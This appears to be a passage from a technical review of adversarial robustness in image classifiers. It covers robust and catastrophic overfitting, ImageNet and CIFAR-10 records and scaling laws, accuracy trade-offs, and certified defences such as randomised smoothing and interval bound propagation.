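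When Lee and colleagues left the hard images out of later training, robust test accuracy improved. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the timing alone. They could not find a general rule for how many images to leave out. Their method keeps all the images but trains the network to be less certain about the harder ones. Most researchers use a simpler remedy. They monitor robust accuracy on a separate set of images and keep the weights from when it was highest. Another remedy is to give the network so many images that it rarely trains on the same one twice.

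### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Replacing the ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step removes most of the extra computation and can still work well. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a robust accuracy of 43.21% for a fast-training model from 2020, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model. But one-step training can also fail suddenly through *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network stays robust to the one-step attack used in training while its accuracy under PGD falls almost to zero.

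Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied this collapse by training a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saving the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. The collapse came between passes 19 and 21 through the training data in three runs. From one saved copy to the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack's direction, which had been close to PGD's, became unrelated to it. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

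Pan tested mixtures of the averaged and current weights in varying proportions to see why training did not reverse the collapse. After the collapse, moving from the averaged to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout. Training follows the slope of that loss, so it had almost no tendency to move the weights back.

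This fits the measurements, but it does not replace the older explanation that the one-step attack itself degrades. Pan computed the training loss with the one-step attack, and the loss is flat largely because that attack no longer finds the harmful changes. The collapse is also an unintended case of obfuscated gradients. Accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

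Pan's remedy is to test the network with PGD after every pass and, if its accuracy has dropped sharply, reset the weights to their running average. He added this to a more elaborate one-step method that had collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. None of the runs with the reset collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly higher than the multi-step method he used for comparison, with about half the computation. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, the case in which Pan measured the collapse, because the running average eventually drifts there too.

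### Attacks measured by another norm

Even a successful run protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, compare ImageNet models that had trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. They also test them with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes to all pixel values, ignoring their signs. Four of the models are:

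| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ViT-g/14, trained on web images | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

An ℓ1 budget of 75, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, would move each value by about an eighth of one step on the 0–255 scale, far less than the four steps these models were trained to resist. But an attacker can concentrate the same budget on 75 values and move each from black to full brightness. ℓ∞ training never includes such a change, so it doesn't teach the network to ignore it.

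The size of this gap depends on the model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small design changes, such as processing the image with a few convolutional layers before cutting it into patches, improved robustness both to the norm used in training and to other norms. In Wang and colleagues' largest model, the ℓ2 gap has almost closed, but ℓ1 robustness is still 24 points below ℓ∞ robustness.

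### CIFAR-10: from 47% to 73.71%

Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy at 8/255 in the 2018 re-test and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training of a small network gives much the same result today. The baseline ResNet-18 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reaches 44.28%. Refinements such as Pan's raise that figure by several points for a ResNet-18. Larger networks trained on far more images set the higher records.

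CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers generate more with a diffusion model, a network that learns from existing pictures to turn random noise into new ones. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reported a robust accuracy of 70.69% using 50 million generated images and no photographs from outside the dataset. A change to the classifier's design raised the record to 71.07% later that year.

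In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%. Their network had 366 million weights and processed 500 million images, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and some real photographs. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

No higher figure has held up since. Bunzel still names MeanSparse as the most robust model on RobustBench, but re-testing did not confirm its higher score. All 98 models on this part of the leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier, so the record has stood for about two years.

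Synthetic images may improve robustness scores partly because some of them resemble the test images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that the test images that gain most in robustness are those most similar to images in the synthetic training set. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. The record holders did not use the test set to select training images, so the experiment does not invalidate their scores. But it suggests that their networks would do worse on new photographs less similar to the training data.

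### ImageNet: from 38% to 71%

Progress on ImageNet began later and has been faster. In 2022 the best RobustBench score at 4/255 was 38.14%, and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) raised it only to 38.61%. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. By 2023 larger networks and better training had brought the record to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues then raised it to 71.0%, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%, by training a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web.

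At that scale, ordinary adversarial training would have needed about 250 times as much computing as the previous record. The team reduced this to 12 times by training in two stages. In the long first stage, the images were only 84 or 112 pixels wide and the attack took one or two steps. In the short second stage, the network trained on full-size images against a three-step attack. For a smaller ViT, robust accuracy was 39.3% after the first stage and 52.5% after the second, so the one- or two-step attack had not led to a collapse.

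Web images come with captions instead of class labels. The team used an existing language network, with its weights fixed, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The team then trained the image network to produce a matching list even when the image had been altered to fool it. To classify an image, the system compares its list with the lists for the names of the 1,000 classes.

The experiments separate the effects of network size and data better than the records do. These figures are for accuracy under 20-step PGD, which is a little easier to resist than AutoAttack:

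| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Training length | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | Standard | 54.7% |
| ViT-H (larger) | None | Standard | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | Standard | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | Longer | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | Longer | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION, 400 million | Longer still | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp, 1.3 billion | Longest | 68.2% |

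The larger network gained almost nothing when trained on ImageNet alone, but it gained 2.2 points with ten times as many images. More varied images helped even when the network processed the same total number. Several things change at once in the last two rows, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data, but the team saw no sign that improvement was levelling off.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack using generated images, which would be a slight improvement if they used the same budget. They still saw overfitting, which they link to swings in the training loss, so a large supply of images does not eliminate it.

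### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

To study how far larger networks and more images can help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks from the WideResNet family, with 6 million to 316 million weights. They used seven sets of synthetic images of different quality and trained on 5 to 100 million images per run, almost always showing each image only once. They measured image quality by the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their sets ranged from 35.54 for the worst to 1.65 for the best.

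They then fitted a formula to the results. With their fitted values, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

where L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so neither a larger network nor more images can reduce it. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy: 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

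For the largest network and 100 million images of the best quality, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. Ten times as many images would raise accuracy by only about three percentage points. With a network of unlimited size and unlimited images of that quality, the loss would stop at 0.56 and accuracy at about 84%. With perfect images, the loss would stop at 0.48 and accuracy near 90%, the predicted plateau.

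According to the formula, the 70.69% model was too large for the amount of computing used to train it and should have been trained on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computing to train a network less than a third of its size, which reached 71.59%. The formula also predicted the loss for two image sets that were not used to fit it.

The team estimated human performance at about 90% in a small test with people. By a much longer extrapolation, they calculated that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match it. That is some 700 million times the computing behind the 73.71% model, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. According to the fitted formula, the most efficient way to use that computing would be to train a network with a few trillion weights on tens of trillions of perfect synthetic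 images.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The curve keeps its shape.** The experiments cover a tiny part of the range up to 10³⁰ operations. The plateau is a constant inferred from how the curve bends within that part. A second formula that also fitted the data well put the constant at 0.52, which lowers the plateau to about 87%.
- **Perfect synthetic images behave as the trend suggests.** No generator had an FID of zero, and FID is only a statistical summary of quality.
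- **Loss and accuracy stay in step.** The conversion fitted the trained networks very closely, but nobody has trained a network near the predicted plateau to check it there.
- **The method stays the same.** All the networks were WideResNets trained with TRADES against a ten-step attack, and another design or training method would have its own constants.

The last assumption matters most, because the plateau is a forecast for one training method, not proof of a limit on all classifiers. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is a good reason to doubt that scaling up the current method will solve even CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and network designs.

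### More data without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also looked for a scaling law, but for a different kind of robustness. They compared how 36 existing image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, handled six groups of altered pictures. The alterations included overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and drawings in place of photographs. The alterations had no size limit and were made without using the models' gradients.

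Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the share of correctly classified images that these alterations turned into errors, and each tenfold increase in network size with a drop of 13.4 points. The figures come from separate fits, and models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or network size. Scale was not the only factor, since the best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to that.

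These results do not show that data alone would protect a model against PGD. The alterations were the same for every model, whereas PGD searches for the change that most harms a particular network's predictions. An ordinary network can classify images correctly despite blur and overlaid patterns and still misclassify every image under a white-box attack.

The team also trained three networks on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns of other shapes, but not the same patterns in new colours. Models trained against ℓ∞ changes are similarly weak against attacks that use another norm.

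## How robust and standard models compare on ordinary images

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinarily trained network that RobustBench lists for reference and 99.50% for the best standard models. The size of the loss in accuracy therefore depends on the comparison, since the robust model makes about 1.2 times as many mistakes as the reference network but more than twelve times as many as the best one.

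Comparing a robust model with the best standard model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust one. However, the two models usually differ in design, size and training data as well as in robustness. Comparing two models with the same architecture removes the difference in design, but the gap measures the effect of robust training itself only when the training data and recipe are also the same.

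### The gap across 186 models

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares the 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with the best standard models and with standard models of the same architecture. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points of clean accuracy. The architecture column covers only robust models for which Bunzel found a published figure for a standard model of the same architecture.

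| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same architecture | Models matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.92 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 4.04 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 13.96 | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 30 |

These averages include old and weak models. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The ten most robust models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model. Bunzel ranked them by AutoAttack score, and re-tests have since lowered some of those scores, including the score of the MeanSparse model he ranked first. If the models are ranked by their best known robust accuracy instead, the top ten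 average 93.52% clean accuracy, so the corrections hardly affect the gap.

The ten most robust models do worse on the other ℓ∞ leaderboards, trailing the best standard model by 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. The best standard model on ImageNet is CoCa, which has 91.0% accuracy and was trained on a huge outside collection of images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Bunzel also calculated the gap to the best standard model without extra data, but he evidently failed to exclude CoCa, because the same 91.0% appears there. The adversarially trained vision transformer that learned from more than a billion web images is a fairer match for CoCa. It is not among the 30 models, and its clean accuracy is 83.9%, 7.1 points below CoCa's.

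The architecture comparison also has problems. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel matched, he found no published figure for the same architecture and used a related one as a stand-in. For example, he compared WideResNet-70-16 with WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer layers and is half as wide. On CIFAR-100, he mistakenly used a stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. He places a model with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies 95.34% for the stand-in, its CIFAR-10 accuracy. The largest architecture gap he gives for CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, implies the same wrong figure. His overall average gap of 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 is therefore too high, and the 13.96 in the table, which leaves out the stand-ins, is more reliable. Some of his chart captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, which is below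 the average in his own tables.

Models with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the standard accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench's ordinarily trained copy of the same network has 94.78%, so the training recipe alone can account for more than a point. Many robust CIFAR models were also trained on millions of synthetic images that the standard models lacked, which probably makes the measured gap too small. On ImageNet, Bunzel chose older standard weights over ones trained with an improved recipe, which may explain why one robust model appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.39 points.

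The accuracy gap between robust and standard models is larger in percentage points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the relative increase in errors is smaller. For the matched models, the error rate roughly triples on CIFAR-10, from about 4% to 12%, and rises from about 22% to 36% on CIFAR-100.

### Same network, same data, same recipe

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, trained networks that differed only in the perturbation budget used in training. They wanted to know whether robust networks resemble one another, but their models also provide a controlled measurement of the accuracy cost. For a ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the results were:

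| ℓ2 budget in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 79.00% |
| 0.25 | 79.28% |
| 0.5 | 77.16% |
| 1 | 74.30% |
| 3 | 69.88% |

The smallest perturbation budget did not lower accuracy on ordinary images, while the largest lowered it by 9.1 points. This pattern is hard to attribute to data or design, since neither changed. The accuracy lost to robustness can't be given as a single number, because it depends on how large a change the model has to resist.

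The loss was greater on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports the clean accuracy of several architectures after standard training and after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3. In three of them, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%, from 65.26% to 50.05% and from 60.97% to 41.03%. Spread evenly over a photograph, a budget of 3 changes each pixel value by about two steps on the 0–255 scale.

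These losses of 15 to 20 points are about twice the average architecture gap that Bunzel found on ImageNet, although his models trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to four steps. Better networks and training recipes probably explain much of the difference. Robust ImageNet models on RobustBench from 2019 average 62.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 average 77.35%. Over the same period, the best standard accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.0%. The accuracy lost at a given perturbation budget has therefore shrunk but not disappeared.

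### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

Some methods aim directly to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. To compare them, we can plot each model by its clean accuracy and robust accuracy. The *frontier* consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. A method that gains clean accuracy by giving up robust accuracy may only move along this frontier. To move the frontier itself, a method has to reach a combination of the two that earlier methods could not.

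Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run a robust and a standard classifier on the same image and average their class probabilities:

(1 − α) · p + α · q

Here p is the standard classifier's list of probabilities, q is the robust classifier's, and the weight α lies between 0.5 and 1. The method relies on the researchers' finding that many robust models are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard models do not behave this way, and an attack can make them almost certain of a wrong label. The mixture therefore ignores the standard model's confidence and gives that model's chosen class a probability of 1.

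Suppose α is 0.6 and the image shows a cat:

| Image | Robust classifier | Standard classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Dog 45%, cat 40% | Cat | Cat 64%, dog 27% |
| Attacked | Cat 85%, truck 2% | Truck | Cat 51%, truck 41% |

On the unaltered image, the standard classifier corrects a low-confidence mistake by the robust classifier. The mixture follows the robust classifier on the attacked image because that classifier is confident enough to outweigh the standard one. The mixture is certain to choose the robust classifier's top class if that class leads every other by at least (1 − α)/α, or 0.67 in this example. Mixing lowers robust accuracy somewhat because an attack that narrows the lead to 0.5 may make the mixture wrong even though the robust classifier alone is still right.

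Bai and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy by transforming the robust classifier's scores so that large leads grow and small ones shrink. The transformation has only three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs retraining. A search over 512 combinations of these numbers finds the one that lets the standard classifier correct the most mistakes on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust classifier must also keep a sufficient lead on 98.5% of the attacked images it had classified correctly.

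| Dataset | Robust classifier, clean | Robust classifier, robust | Mixture, clean | Mixture, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | about 78.9% | about 59.6% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The CIFAR-100 result is the most striking, as clean accuracy rises by 7.9 points while robust accuracy falls by 0.9. An earlier method from the same group, adaptive smoothing, trains an extra network to set the mixing weight. With the same robust classifier, it has higher clean accuracy on RobustBench (85.21%), but its robust accuracy is only 38.72%.

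Bai and colleagues tested whether mixing two networks gives a better balance of accuracy and robustness than adjusting TRADES. They trained four TRADES networks with different values of the weight β, then mixed the most accurate with the most robust. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mixtures offered a better balance than the TRADES networks with intermediate values of β. A TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the original, although the team had not adjusted the training settings for its size.

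Mixing therefore improves the middle of the accuracy-robustness frontier but does not raise the highest robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model that currently holds the record for robust accuracy is 4 points more robust than MixedNUTS and 1.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. Part of the gain from mixing comes from the extra images used to train the standard classifiers. The method's inventors measured its robust accuracy with their own adaptive attack. They designed it to work around the loss of gradients caused by replacing the standard model's probabilities with 0 and 1. Outsiders have often lowered such figures for other defences, so an independent attack would be a useful check.

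### Changing what the network learns

Other researchers try to improve the balance between accuracy and robustness within a single network. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) measured how much an attack changed the class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training has already made the network too insensitive to changes in the images where the attack succeeded, and that the main problem is a decision boundary too close to those images. This contradicts the common view that adversarial training lowers accuracy because the network learns too little from the hardest attacked images.

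The RPAT method trains a model so that its scores change steadily as the attacker alters the image more. During training, it computes the scores for the original image, the attacked image and the image halfway between them. If the correct class scores 6 on the original and 2 on the attacked image, a halfway score of 4 brings no penalty, but a score of 5.5 does, because most of the drop then comes in the second half.

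The measurement does not prove that over-learning causes the loss of accuracy. Images that start close to a boundary need only a small change in their scores to cross it, so a smaller change among successful attacks is not surprising. RPAT could still work for another reason, such as making the boundary smoother.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that an attack could push across the decision boundary with only a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the attack on these images during training improved the network's clean accuracy and hardly affected its robustness, while weakening it on the other images clearly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a weaker attack on images near the boundary. It also trains the network so that its output for a blend of two attacked versions of an image matches the blend of its outputs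 for the unattacked versions.

The table gives results for MART and ReBAT on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. MART is a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. ReBAT, a 2023 method, rebalances the relative strengths of the network and the attacker during training.

| Network and starting method | Addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
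|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | RPAT | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | RPAT | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% |
| ResNet-18, MART | RPAT | 77.93% → 75.44% | 46.70% → 47.03% |
| WideResNet-34-10, ReBAT | RPAT | 85.25% → 86.76% | 54.78% → 54.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | RAAT | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| PreActResNet-18, ReBAT | RAAT | 82.09% → 82.76% | 50.72% → 51.65% |

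Four of the six combinations improve both clean and robust accuracy, so they improve the trade-off between the two for a network of that size. The additions to TRADES and MART only raise one kind of accuracy by lowering the other. A second version of RAAT, which extends MART, reaches 79.70% clean and 47.50% robust accuracy on a ResNet-18. Both figures are higher than MART's but lower than those of the first version.

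The gains are small enough for run-to-run variation to matter. Wang and Liu report that adding RPAT to ReBAT on a PreActResNet-18 raised clean accuracy by 0.54 points and robust accuracy by 0.28. *Robust Alignment*, which has the same first author, reports gains of 0.18 and 0.03 points for the same combination.

RAAT's gains are also small. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of about 93%, and RAAT recovers less than one of the roughly ten points lost in adversarial training. Adding training images has helped much more. RobustBench lists a PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images at 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, which is 4.6 and 6.9 points above the best RAAT result for that architecture. The two training methods differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of data accounts for more of the loss than the choice of objective.

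Constrained training lets users choose the balance more directly, by stating how much loss on unaltered images they will accept instead of guessing a fixed weight, as TRADES requires. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, sets a limit ρ on this loss and minimises the loss on attacked images within that limit. During training, the weight on the loss for unaltered images rises when that loss exceeds ρ and falls when it is below ρ.

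In Robey's CIFAR-10 tests with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, raising the limit ρ lowered clean accuracy and increased robust accuracy, so adjusting it trades one for the other. Robey also reports that the method as a whole improved on earlier ones on both measures with a ResNet-18, which would mean a better trade-off for that network.

### Which classes lose most

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and co-workers with first documenting the problem in 2021, when they found that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes. Later work showed that the pattern is systematic. On CIFAR-10, cats and deer are the most vulnerable classes, according to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025). A model with 50% robust accuracy overall could resist attacks on 65% of the images in one class but only 35% in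 another, and an attacker who can choose the target would choose the weaker class.

Most of this evidence concerns attacked images, but the unevenness extends to ordinary ones. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that ten further passes of adversarial training at a budget of 0.03 reduced a standard ImageNet ResNet-50's clean accuracy and widened the differences in error rates between classes. Someone deploying a robust model therefore needs to know its accuracy on the classes that matter for the task, which an average loss of eight points does not reveal.

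Researchers have tried to even out robustness across classes by giving weak classes more weight or by adapting the strength of the attack to each class. The method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* made the cat and deer classes considerably more robust to a 100-step PGD attack, while some stronger classes became slightly less robust. Changing the labels during training improved the balance between classes in the ImageNet experiment.

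### Robust models as a starting point for other tasks

Lower accuracy on ImageNet does not make a robust network worse for every purpose. In *transfer learning*, researchers adapt a network trained on one dataset to another, often because the new task has too few images to train one from scratch. Among standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, so one would expect robust networks to transfer poorly.

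In the simplest test by Salman and colleagues, the best robust networks had higher average accuracy than standard networks on unaltered images in all 12 classification tasks. The researchers kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the output of its next-to-last layer. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on CIFAR-10, but the median gain was below three points, and three tasks showed almost no difference.

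The advantage shrank when the team retrained all the weights for the new task. Robust starting points did better on nine tasks, the same on one and slightly worse on two, and the largest gain was 3 points. The best robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

Among networks trained with the same perturbation budget of 3, those with higher accuracy on clean ImageNet images also did better on CIFAR-10. This suggests that robustness and accuracy both help transfer, and that a robust network's added robustness helps more than its lower accuracy hurts.

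The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. The CIFAR images are small, and the team had to enlarge them. Salman and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore larger changes also ignores the fine detail needed to tell similar classes apart. When they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the budget affected transfer accuracy much more similarly across tasks, as expected under this explanation.

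## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall whenever someone finds a better attack, but a proof removes that risk. A *certified* classifier returns a radius along with its answer for an image, and no change smaller than that radius can alter the answer, even if the attacker has the whole model and unlimited time. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius.

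The guarantee holds only for changes measured by one norm, so it does not cover a sticker or a rotated object that exceeds the radius. It also ensures only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is provably stable at every radius and has a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy together with clean accuracy.

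### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to certify any classifier f, however large, by using a smoothed version of it. For an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

Suppose f answers "cat" for at least a share p of all noisy copies, and p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then answers "cat" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

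R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works out the most harm that a change δ could do:

1. The change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ and leaves its shape the same.
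2. The old and new clouds overlap, so f cannot answer "cat" for 90% of one and hardly any of the other.
3. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" for 90% of the old cloud, the one that does so least often for the new cloud has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ.
4. For that worst classifier, the share of "cat" answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. A change of length 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%. A change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "cat" can lose the vote.

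Since f might be that worst classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' program classified 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to compute a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance that a certified radius is too large. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Sampling also caps the radius at 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is only about 0.99993.

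Answering without certifying is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies, but the program abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the winner but may be able to make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

### More noise, and how to remove it

For the same p, doubling the noise level σ doubles the radius. But noise also hides the object, which lowers p and makes more of the votes wrong. Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on noisy photographs to reduce this effect, but clean accuracy was still only 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by eight steps each.

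*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) improved on this by removing the noise before classifying. It used an existing diffusion model, starting from the stage that matches noise of strength σ, to estimate the clean image in a single step, and a standard classifier then labelled that estimate. The denoiser and classifier together take the place of f, so the proof applies unchanged. Diffusion-based purification uses similar denoisers but doesn't come with this proof.

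This raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 57% to 71.1%, with no retraining. The results for three noise levels show the trade-off:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

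On its own, the same classifier has a clean accuracy of 88.6%, so certification lowers it by about 6 points at the lowest noise level and 29 at the highest. The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is about 3.2σ here because the team used 10,000 copies of each photograph.

A single denoising step worked better than the usual sequence of many steps, which produces sharper pictures but adds details that may belong to another class. Training the diffusion model on the full range of noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, accuracy was 72.3% with this model, compared with 60.1% with one trained only at that noise level.

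### Interval bounds and certified training

Unlike smoothing, which needs no knowledge of what happens inside the network, *interval bound propagation* tracks the effect of every allowed change through the layers. It starts with a range for each pixel value, such as 8/255 either side of the original, then computes a range for each number in each successive layer, ending with the differences between the class scores. The image is certified if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout these ranges.

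*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives a rule for computing a layer's output ranges from its input ranges and its weight matrix W. The centres of the output ranges are W times the centres of the input ranges, and their widths are |W| times the input widths, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. This suits the ℓ∞ norm, which also gives each pixel value its own range.

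Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds are loose. Suppose two pixel values a and b can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One layer computes a + b and a − b + 1, which both range from 0.8 to 1.2. The next layer adds the two and subtracts 1. Interval arithmetic gives a final range of 0.6 to 1.4, but the result is 2a, which ranges only from 0.8 to 1.2. The computed range is too wide because the method ignores that b raises one number exactly as much as it lowers the other. If the correct answer requires a score above 0.7, the proof fails even though the network is robust. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

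An exact check determines whether any allowed change to an image would alter the classifier's answer. For ordinary networks, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values.

*Certified training* makes a network easier to check by training it to lower the loss calculated from the worst scores in the ranges computed for its outputs. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses a lower bound because PGD may miss the worst change to the image. Certified training gives networks narrower ranges but lower clean accuracy.

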